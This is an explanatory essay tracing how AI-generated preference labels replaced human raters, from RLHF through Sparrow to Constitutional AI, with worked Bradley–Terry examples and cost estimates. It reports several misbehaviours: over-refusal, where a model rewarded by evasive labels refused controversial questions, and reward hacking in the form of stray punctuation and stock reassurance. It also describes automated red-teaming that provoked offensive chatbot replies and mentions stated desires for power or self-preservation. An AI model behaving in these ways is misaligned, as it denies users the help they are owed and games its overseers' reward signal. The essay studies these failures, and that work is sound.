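# From human to AI-generated preference labels, 2022 to 2024: independent discovery or rapid follow-on?

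## What is a preference label, and why replace the human rater?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chat models collect these labels in bulk and use them to tune an already fluent model to write the kind of answers people want. Paid human raters normally supplied the labels, but Anthropic in December 2022, Google in 2023 and Meta in January 2024 each published a method in which a language model supplied them instead.

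Did these groups, and others working in the same months, arrive at the idea independently, or did they follow one paper? Historians of science call a discovery made independently by two or more people or groups a *multiple*. A *follow-on* takes up, tests or extends an idea learned from others. Dates, citations and careers help to tell the two apart, but how far the new methods departed from the old one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also matters.

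### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chat model what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The model produces two answers. Answer A tells the tenant to ask in writing for an itemised list of deductions and explains how small-claims court works. Answer B says that deposit disputes are common and suggests finding a lawyer. A rater reads both and picks A, and that choice is one preference label.

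*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used many such picks to train a better model, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. A model at this stage, before any preference training, is called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) baseline.

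Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to read a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

In the last stage, the model in training, called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer with no further labelling by contractors, and a learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

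The step from picks to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common way to model such comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, the gap is 1. The predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is then 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%.

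Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising pick moves the scores more. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same 73%. OpenAI therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own written answers.

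The formula also works with a soft label, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, rather than a single winner. Training then moves the gap towards about 0.85, the value that yields 70%. Human raters rarely give probabilities, but language models produce them routinely.

One safeguard belongs to the standard recipe. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy under pressure to score well can drift into text that scores highly and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the SFT baseline. The penalty does not catch everything. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the published version of Google's 2023 comparison, noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with superfluous full stops and spaces, and suspected reward hacking. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning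 from AI feedback: the same procedure with a model supplying some or all of the labels or rewards.)

### Where a model can stand in for a person

There are three places in this procedure where a developer can put a model in a person's seat.

Models already write most of the pairs that raters compare. People write the example answers for the first stage, but a model can write those too. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method did this for harmful requests by having a model criticise and revise its own replies.

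To label a pair of answers, a developer shows a judge model the prompt, both answers and an instruction, and asks which answer is better. The rest of the process stays the same, and the reward model trains on these labels as it would on human ones. RLAIF usually refers to this substitution.

*Giving the reward directly.* The developer drops the reward model and has the judge model score each answer as the policy writes it. In Lee and colleagues' version, called direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The judge has to run throughout training, whereas labelling needs it only once per pair. But this method avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from an early policy's answers and become less reliable as the policy's writing changes.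 The usual remedy is to train a new reward model on fresh comparisons.

Some rewards need neither a rater nor a judge. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against its tests (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). These checks are not preference labels and have a separate history.

Replacing the human rater was a less radical change than it may seem, because in RLHF the reward already comes from a model, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out about their predecessors in *Constitutional AI*. The scores that shaped InstructGPT came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which predicted what a contractor would have preferred. RLAIF changed the source of that model's standards from human choices, typically tens of thousands of them, to a written instruction and whatever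 the AI judge had learned in its own earlier training, which may itself have included human labels. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, and they kept using human labels for helpfulness and used model-generated labels only for harmlessness.

Replacing the human rater was a short step from common practice, which is consistent with both independent discovery and rapid follow-on. Several laboratories could easily have taken that step on their own, or a laboratory could have copied it within weeks of reading about it.

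### Why anyone wanted a substitute

Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When the team trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's preferences 69.6% of the time.

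The Bradley–Terry model predicts some disagreement between human raters. If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, two raters chosen at random will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A judge model that agrees with a human rater 75% of the time is therefore not obviously worse than a second human rater.

Model labels may also be more biased than human ones. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and model labels as consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias that every label shares. Lee and colleagues warn that training on a model's labels may amplify that model's biases in the policy.

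A label is also valid only for the instructions the rater was following. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant trained on their choices often refused to answer controversial questions.

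Fixing human labels means rewriting the instructions and collecting the labels again, which is slow. Lambert describes six-week contracts with labelling companies. With a judge model, researchers can edit the prompt and rerun the comparisons. Bai and colleagues list this faster revision as one of their four motives. The other three are to supervise AI systems with the help of AI, to get rid of evasive answers, and to make a model's governing principles easier to see.

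Another fair reason to replace human raters is that they have to read the harmful text they label. OpenAI's contractors ticked boxes for sexual content, violence and encouragement of self-harm. Using a judge model spares people that reading, but Constitutional AI relieved them of only part of the job, since many of its harmful prompts came from crowdworkers who had been asked to bait a model into expressing harmful content.

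Lee and colleagues also estimated that labelling by model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling by people. The prompt to compare two summaries of a Reddit post ran to 830 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the judge model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. They ran each pair twice, with the order of the summaries reversed, because judge models tend to favour an answer for its position. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, the two runs come to 5.7 cents per pair.

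The estimate for human labelling applies the list price of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words of an average post with its two summaries, which gives 67 cents per comparison. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost a little over $5,000 with the model and a little over $60,000 with people.

The estimate is rough because it omits the costs of training raters, hiring experts at higher fees and setting up the judge model, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses GPT-4's prices, although the labels in their experiments came from Google's PaLM 2. And it counts one pass per ordering, although the judge makes two, first to write its reasoning and then to reread the prompt with that reasoning and give a verdict. If the provider charged for that second reading in full, the model's label would cost about 11 cents and its cost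 advantage would shrink to about sixfold. But the human figure also looks low. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 to more than $10, and a model's at under one cent.

Model prices have fallen since then. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the price of GPT-4-level output at about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $1.50 two years later. The same calculation, again with 830 and 61 tokens, gives the following results at the November 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and at OpenAI's standard rate for Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model.

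| Labeller | Price | Cost of one label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud raters, 2023 | $0.11 per 50 words | 67 cents |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 read / $60 written, per million tokens | 5.7 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | $8 / $40 | 1.8 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 2026 | $2 / $10 | 0.45 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.02 cents |

The lower rows make the new models look somewhat too cheap, because 61 tokens is very little reasoning by current standards. Once GPT-6.2 Astra writes more than about 550 tokens per pass, its label costs more than GPT-4's did in 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the market, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the price of running the frontier models of the day rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were bigger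 and reasoned at greater length. A laboratory can now get labels of GPT-4's quality for almost nothing, but if it uses the best judge available and lets it write 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, it pays about 17 cents per label at Astra's rates, three times Google's 2023 figure for a model and a quarter of its figure for a person.

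## What had been tried before December 2022?

Researchers first brought AI into supervision because they worried that models would one day write answers too hard for people to judge, not because raters were expensive. This concern motivated two OpenAI papers in 2018. How big a step Constitutional AI took depends on whether developers had already prompted a language model to pick the better of two answers, and trained on its picks, in these papers or the work that followed.

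### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue for rival answers in front of a human judge, who decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The judge can know far less than the debaters. For example, suppose one agent states how many primes lie below a very large number, and must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

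The debate scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treated that as an empirical question. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits, because dialogue models were still far from human performance. An image classifier stood in for the human judge and saw only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when debating agents revealed the pixels.

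A verdict on a debate is a kind of preference label that comes with arguments. Irving and colleagues also expected human time to be scarce, and suggested that a model trained to predict the human verdict could judge most debates. But such a model is equivalent to the reward model in RLHF, and its standards come from people's choices. Debate is still a proposal under study, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists research problems that must be solved before a safety argument could rely on it.

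Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines the replies. The model then trains to produce the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as when it was trained on the correct answers.

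A remark about future work brings amplification closer to RLAIF. Christiano and colleagues suspected that, for many important tasks, developers would learn a reward function from the human-and-AI team and train the model to maximise it. AI help would then enter the reward, but the person would still decide what counted as a good answer, because the method has no other source for that judgment.

### Trained judges as a source of reward

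By 2022 DeepMind was training language models on other models' scores. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would provoke a chatbot into offensive replies. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt. A chatbot built on Gopher answered them, and a much smaller classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time.

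The team then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − *r*), where *r* was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The reward was 2.3 when *r* was 90% and 0.1 when *r* was 10%. The best question-writer drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, largely by asking similar questions over and over. Of its questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

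No person read the replies during this training. But the classifier had learned what counts as offensive from labelled conversations, and it scored each reply separately instead of comparing replies. The training also used these scores to update the attacker and did not change the chatbot.

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, used a model's judgements to train the assistant itself. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules in plain English, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They gave each rater one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, then record whether it did. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to answer Yes or No when given a conversation and asked whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the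 average of these rule scores with the score from an ordinary reward model. People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a given rule succeeded 8% of the time.

In a separate test, writing the rules down made it easier to detect conversations that broke them. Two raters checked each of 538 conversations against the rules, and the team trained one classifier that was given the individual rules and another that learned only whether a conversation had broken any of them. The team compared them by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random conversation that broke a rule above a random one that didn't. The first classifier scored 0.85 and the second 0.77. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. Raters also agreed with each other more about specific rules than about harm in general.

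Of these systems, Sparrow is the closest in design to Constitutional AI. It uses a language model to judge whether a response breaks a written rule, and the result becomes part of the reward. But Sparrow lacked a model that could apply a rule from its text alone. Chinchilla had learned to apply the rules from human judgements of violations, and human preferences still determined which answer was better overall.

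Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes, including that they had collected less human-labelled data on those rules to protect their raters. A developer short of human labels for the most unpleasant material had good reason to want a way to judge responses without them.

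### Critique and revision

Other researchers had worked out both halves of Constitutional AI's critique-and-revision stage by June 2022.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, thought raters' effort was better spent writing comments than choosing between two answers, because a comment carries more information. They wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and had InstructGPT produce 20 revisions of each summary. Using a model that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, they kept the revision closest to the comment. After fine-tuning on these revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time.

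The comments' contribution is less certain. The new model won 57% of comparisons against a GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries, with a standard error of five points, so chance could account for a good part of the lead. The experiment did show that revising text as instructed required a large model. When told to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 7 billion.

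A model chose the training examples here, but only by how close they were to what a person had written, and the person supplied all the criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had models write criticism as well. They fine-tuned models on labellers' critiques of summaries, then asked labellers to find faults in new summaries, some with eight model-written critiques beside them and some without. Labellers found about 50% more faults when they had the critiques.

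Some of those extra faults could have been spurious, and reviewers could have accepted them because a model had suggested them. So the team had other labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers caught the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without.

A less prominent part of the same work comes closer to a preference label. The models had also learned to answer Yes or No to whether a summary contained a flaw, and the team turned the two probabilities into a score:

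P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Saunders and colleagues used this score to pick the best of eight answers and to decide whether a revised answer was better than the original. The second use in effect produces a preference label, because the model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They did not train on those choices. They hoped that critiques would eventually give a better training signal, but at the time they were measuring how well the idea might work. Their model had also learned its Yes and No judgments from human labels, as Sparrow's judge had.

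The researchers noticed that the labels might not be essential. As a baseline, they prompted an InstructGPT-style model that had not been trained on critiques. It wrote surprisingly helpful critiques, though less often than the specialised model did.

### A verdict from a prompt

The best evidence that a prompt could be enough came from Anthropic in July 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, came close to this on a wide range of multiple-choice questions.

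The prompt had to list the options with letters, so that the model's whole answer was a single token such as "B". If the model has to write the answer out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, and the probability of either one becomes a poor measure of the model's confidence.

When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Ranking the options was evidently easier for the models than deciding whether any of them was correct. This weakness matters less for preference labels, which only require a comparison between options.

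They then had a model assess its own answers. After the model answered a question, they showed it the answer in a second prompt and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability of "A" as the answer's score. With no examples in the prompt, the score was near 50% for most answers, but with 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated. Answers that scored above 50% were correct much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar pattern across several model families, in which one version of the gap between checking and generating grows steadily with the computing power used for pretraining.

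In another experiment the 52-billion-parameter model learned to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. On trivia questions its AUC was 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. When the task was to fill in a passage's missing last word, the AUC was 0.606, and it rose after the team trained the predictor on that task too.

Kadavath and colleagues hoped their results would help "bootstrap more extensive forms of self or intermodel supervision", which fairly describes what Anthropic published five months later. Bai and colleagues cite the calibration result as their reason to expect that the probabilities a model assigns to two lettered options would make reliable soft labels. But the July experiments used questions whose answers someone can look up, such as whether George Washington was the first president, rather than questions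 of judgment, such as which of two replies to an angry tenant is better. No one had yet used the model's verdicts to train a model to write better answers.

### Training without any labels

In October 2022, Google researchers trained a model on its own output without using a judge. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, questions without the answers. PaLM wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the chains that reached the most common final answer. One of their examples asks for the total of a $90 restaurant bill with a 20% tip. Two chains reach $108, while a third calculates the tip on only part of the bill and reaches $96, so the method keeps the first two and discards the third.

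On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting at test time in both cases. Winning answers could be wrong, but the wrong ones tended to win by narrower margins, so they added little noise to the training data. People supplied the questions and a few worked examples to imitate, but no one marked any answers right or wrong.

This work went further in removing human judgement from training than anything else published in this line before December 2022. It did so by counting matching answers, which works only when the final answers are short and either match or don't. Thirty-two letters of advice about a deposit would all differ, so a vote could not choose among them.

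### The missing combination

| Work | Where the verdict came from | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | A person, or a model trained to predict one (proposed) | Reward for debaters |
| Christiano and colleagues | A person with AI assistants | Answers to imitate |
| Perez and colleagues | A classifier trained on labelled conversations | Reward for an attacker |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Similarity to a human comment | Choosing training examples |
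| Saunders and colleagues | A model trained on human Yes/No labels | Choosing answers, no training |
| Kadavath and colleagues | A prompted model | Measurement |
| Glaese and colleagues | A model trained on human rule judgements | Reward for the assistant |
| Huang and colleagues | A vote among the model's own answers | Choosing training examples |

By the autumn of 2022, researchers had published methods for having models apply written rules, write critiques and revisions, and give calibrated probabilities for lettered options, as well as for reinforcement learning on a model's verdicts. Anthropic had also released a suitable set of prompts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), consisting of 38,961 human-written attacks on its own models.

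None of these works prompted a language model to choose the better of two answers and then trained a reward model on its choices. Three laboratories came close. DeepMind rewarded an assistant using a model's verdicts on whether it had followed written rules, but had trained that model on human judgements. OpenAI had a model choose between an answer and its revision, but had also trained that model on human judgements and did not use its choices for training. Anthropic could get usable verdicts from a model by prompting alone, but had so far asked only about matters of fact.

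## How did Constitutional AI replace human harmlessness labels?

In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published on 15 December 2022, Bai and colleagues used a language model instead of crowdworkers to choose the less harmful of two answers. Crowdworkers still chose the more helpful one. The model judged harmfulness using a "constitution", a short list of plain-English instructions called principles.

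Training had two stages. In the first, a model rewrote its own harmful answers, which gave the policy a decent starting point. The second stage, which Bai and colleagues named RLAIF, produced the preference labels.

### Rewriting harmful answers

The first stage began with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone. Such a model tends to do whatever the user wants. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an invented app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. Next, they instructed it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

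Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, each a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general, and a few cover narrower concerns, such as whether the reply suits young children or sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. Every prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a principle drawn at random each time. The model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, so the team put worked examples at the top of the prompt.

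Drawing principles at random could take a reply in odd directions. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already refused and suggested food banks, and the second critique called it perfect. The third critique called for stronger condemnation. The fourth principle drawn seems to have been the one about children, because the critique said that talk of illegality might be too intense for them. The final revision dropped the law altogether, and it is hard to call it better than the first. Bai and colleagues thought the same was true overall. Their impression was that the first revision removed most of the harm, later ones changed little, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

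Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but for large ones the difference was negligible. They kept the critiques because written reasoning might make the process easier to inspect, which is a weak justification if the reasoning is often wrong. The number of principles made no visible difference to harmlessness scores. They expected a longer list to produce more varied revisions but did not measure this.

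The prompts numbered 182,831. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a language model wrote the rest. Four revisions each gives about 731,000 revised replies. The researchers mixed these with about 271,000 replies from the helpful model to ordinary requests, to preserve its usefulness, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the lot. (A pretrained model has only learned to predict text. The abstract speaks of fine-tuning "the original model", but the method section specifies a pretrained one.)

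Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than the helpful model that had written its training data, but more harmful than a model trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. So rewriting alone did not replace the human labels. It mattered more as preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only encourage answers that the policy sometimes writes. If the policy always recommends the hacking app, the judge has no better answer to choose.

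### From a verdict to a soft label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each red-team prompt. A separate judge model then received the conversation, one principle and both replies, marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". The researchers recorded the probability of each letter as the next piece of text. The judge was usually a pretrained model with no training in answering questions, so the prompt began with several worked examples of the task.

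This stage has its own list of 16 principles, all for comparing replies. One is to identify the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is to identify the reply that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three include a warning against choosing replies that are preachy, accusatory or condescending.

Suppose that, for the wifi question, reply A explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while reply B is a one-line refusal. The judge gives "A" a log-probability of −1.2 and "B" a log-probability of −2.0. To get the label, the researchers turn these back into probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1:

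e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.301 and e^(−2.0) ≈ 0.135

P(A) ≈ 0.301 / (0.301 + 0.135) ≈ 0.69, and P(B) ≈ 0.31

The rescaling throws away whatever probability the judge gave to continuations other than the two letters.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits a 0.69 label best when it scores A 0.8 points above B, which equals the difference between the judge's log-probabilities for the two responses. A hard label, which assigns 1 to A and 0 to B, sets no such target. Widening the gap always lowers the penalty a little, so training keeps widening it. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones and credited the judge's calibration, which Anthropic had measured that summer.

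For each comparison, "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" drew one of the 16 principles at random. It reports, as an impression and without a number, that this made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. This makes sense because any single wording has its own biases. A judge that looks for the reply Gandhi might give will probably favour somewhat solemn replies, and if every label came from that principle, every label would share that bias. Varying the principle turns part of the shared bias into noise, but not a bias common to all 16 principles or to the judge itself.

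### Clamping an overconfident judge

Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason before choosing the less harmful reply. They replaced the pretrained model with the helpful RLHF model, which writes better chains of thought, and added the phrase "Let's think step-by-step". The reasoning made the judge more accurate, but it also pushed the probabilities used as labels near 0 or 1, even when the choice was close. A chain of thought usually ends by stating which reply is less harmful, and the matching letter is then almost certain to follow.

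One remedy is to sample many chains of thought for the same pair. If seven out of ten favour A, the label is 0.7, at ten times the cost. Bai and colleagues chose a cheaper one and clamped the probabilities, so that any value above 60% became 60% and any value below 40% became 40%. The formula shows how much difference this makes to the reward:

| Label for the preferred answer | Best-fitting score gap |
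|---|---|
| 0.69, the soft label worked out above | 0.8 |
| 0.99, typical after a chain of thought | 4.6 |
| 0.80, after clamping to 20–80% | 1.4 |
| 0.60, after clamping to 40–60% | 0.4 |

Without clamping, the policies learned to write more extreme replies. This may be because an unclamped verdict gives the policy about eleven times as much reward for the same improvement (see table), while the penalty for drifting from its starting point stays the same. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so Constitutional AI used the narrower range for its main results.

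Clamping is a crude fix. When nearly every verdict starts out close to 0 or 1, it turns nearly every label into either 0.4 or 0.6, which shows which reply won but not how clearly. The version with reasoning therefore used something closer to hard labels moved toward 0.5, while the version without reasoning used finely graded soft labels.

### What people still supplied

Constitutional AI trained its reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still provided about 43% of the labels. It then applied ordinary RLHF to the first-stage model, using nearly 1.3 million prompts, about 14% of them written by people.

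People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and some of the adversarial prompts. They had more influence in the chain-of-thought version, because the model that judged responses had been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels.

Bai and colleagues expected that human helpfulness labels could also be eliminated by starting from a pretrained model and prompting it extensively, but they left this to future work. They released their principles and example prompts in a public repository, so anyone who wanted to follow them had the materials and a stated next step.

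### The crowdworkers' verdict

To compare the finished models, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models replied at every turn, and picked the reply they preferred. Some conversations tested helpfulness and others harmlessness. Bai and colleagues converted the picks to Elo scores, where only the differences between scores matter. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. They tested 24 snapshots (copies of the models saved at different points in training), with 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. If the harmlessness comparisons were evenly spread, each snapshot took part in about 680, which is enough to detect large differences but may be too few to detect small ones.

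The policies trained on AI labels scored well above both kinds of RLHF model on harmlessness and were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Adding the chain of thought made the policy slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

The sample replies show what the crowdworkers were responding to. The two models differed most on questions that sound offensive but have a decent answer. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness refused to respond, while the Constitutional AI model described racial bias in arrests, charges, sentencing and legal defence. They differed in the same way when asked how to get rid of homeless people. When asked about depression or a violent husband, both models gave sensible advice and pointed to a helpline or professional help.

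### Why this was not a clean comparison of labels

Bai and colleagues concluded that AI labels had matched or exceeded human labels for harmlessness. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the human and AI labelers followed different instructions.

The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which Anthropic had simply asked workers to choose the more harmless reply, and they rewarded evasion. For the new tests, Anthropic told evaluators that when two replies were similarly harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The evaluators were therefore penalizing the RLHF model for the evasiveness that the earlier workers had rewarded. The judge model, by contrast, applied principles that the researchers had written with the new aim in mind.

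Bai and colleagues say the change of instructions mattered a good deal. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was far less harmful than one trained for helpfulness alone. Under the new instructions, that gap shrank sharply. The harmlessness score of the model trained for both also fell later in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness.

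A later experiment shows that the scoring method can change a model's harmlessness ranking. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a policy that became evasive after long training. Evaluators who penalised evasion lowered its harmlessness score. But a model that predicts people's harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, without penalising evasion, ranked the same policy the least harmful of three. Bai and colleagues had used a similar 0–4 measure in 2022, on 64 held-out prompts. On that measure, the RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness improved steadily throughout training, as did the Constitutional AI models.

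The old labels also came mostly from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while the new evaluators came from Surge AI. The Constitutional AI policies began reinforcement learning from the first-stage model, which was already fairly harmless, whereas the RLHF policies began from a plain pretrained model. Some of Constitutional AI's final lead may therefore come from the rewriting stage rather than from who labelled the pairs.

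The 2022 results don't show whether a model labels better than a person working from the same instructions. A clean test would have required giving new human raters the same pairs of replies and the same instructions, then training a second reward model on their choices. Anthropic did not run that test, and avoiding the expense of human labeling was much of the point. The experiment does show that when a developer changes its standard for a good reply, it can get a model that people prefer by the new standard without collecting any new human labels for harmlessness.

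### When training ran too long

Policies that trained for too long against this reward model became harsh with users or repeated stock phrases. One over-trained policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly said no, then told the user that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Bai and colleagues found similar boilerplate in most of its replies to red-team prompts. A principle that favours the more caring reply could produce this, because a line of reassurance makes almost any answer look a little kinder and so earns reward even where it makes no sense.

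Milder cases appear among the samples that Bai and colleagues chose to show the finished model's behaviour. When a user asked whether you can trust Asians, the model rejected the stereotype. It also urged the user to learn about racism to become "an equal opportunity employer", though the user had not mentioned employing anyone, and recommended therapy if they were struggling with these issues.

As remedies, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, rotated the principles, and used soft or clamped labels. They judged most of these changes by reading samples. Someone still has to notice when a principle produces bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that reducing human feedback makes it easier to deploy a model that few people have observed.

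### One principle or many?

The researchers who chose the 16 principles described their choice as ad hoc. Kundu and colleagues examined how much the choice mattered, using models with 175 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion in the main 2022 experiments.

"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" first targeted five traits that ordinary harmlessness training had missed, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. It used four principles for each trait, had a pretrained model label pairs of replies, and trained a reward model on the labels. Pairs written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model made better training data than pairs from the 175-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's replies probably differed more from each other, and a reward model learns very little from comparing two nearly identical replies.

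Then they relabelled the same pairs using principles that mentioned none of the traits. The new principles were nine phrasings of one idea, doing what is best for humanity, so the "single principle" in the paper's abstract is a slight simplification. Only the principles had changed, so any difference in the reward model had to come from them, which makes this a much cleaner design than the 2022 comparison. The general principles did almost as well as the specific ones on several traits. They did badly on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time and guessing would have scored 50%. The judge apparently missed the link between that trait and human welfare, which is not obvious.

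The general principles also did well on ordinary harm. Kundu and colleagues assembled 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had all agreed which reply was less harmful. A reward model trained on a broader set of prompts with the humanity principles picked the less harmful reply more often than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is better evidence for AI labels than the Elo results, because the standard was unanimous human judgment. The comparison still somewhat favors the model trained on AI labels, because the other model had to balance harmlessness against helpfulness and the test measured only harmlessness.

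Finally, they trained three policies from the same starting point on the same prompts:

| Labels behind the reward model | Crowdworkers' judgment of the policy |
|---|---|
| 97,706 AI labels from the humanity principles | As harmless as the standard version after 250 steps, then evasive and steadily less helpful |
| The same, plus 97,706 human helpfulness labels | As helpful as the standard version and nearly as harmless |
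| 97,706 AI labels from the 2022 principles, clamped to 40–60%, plus 97,706 human helpfulness labels | The standard version |

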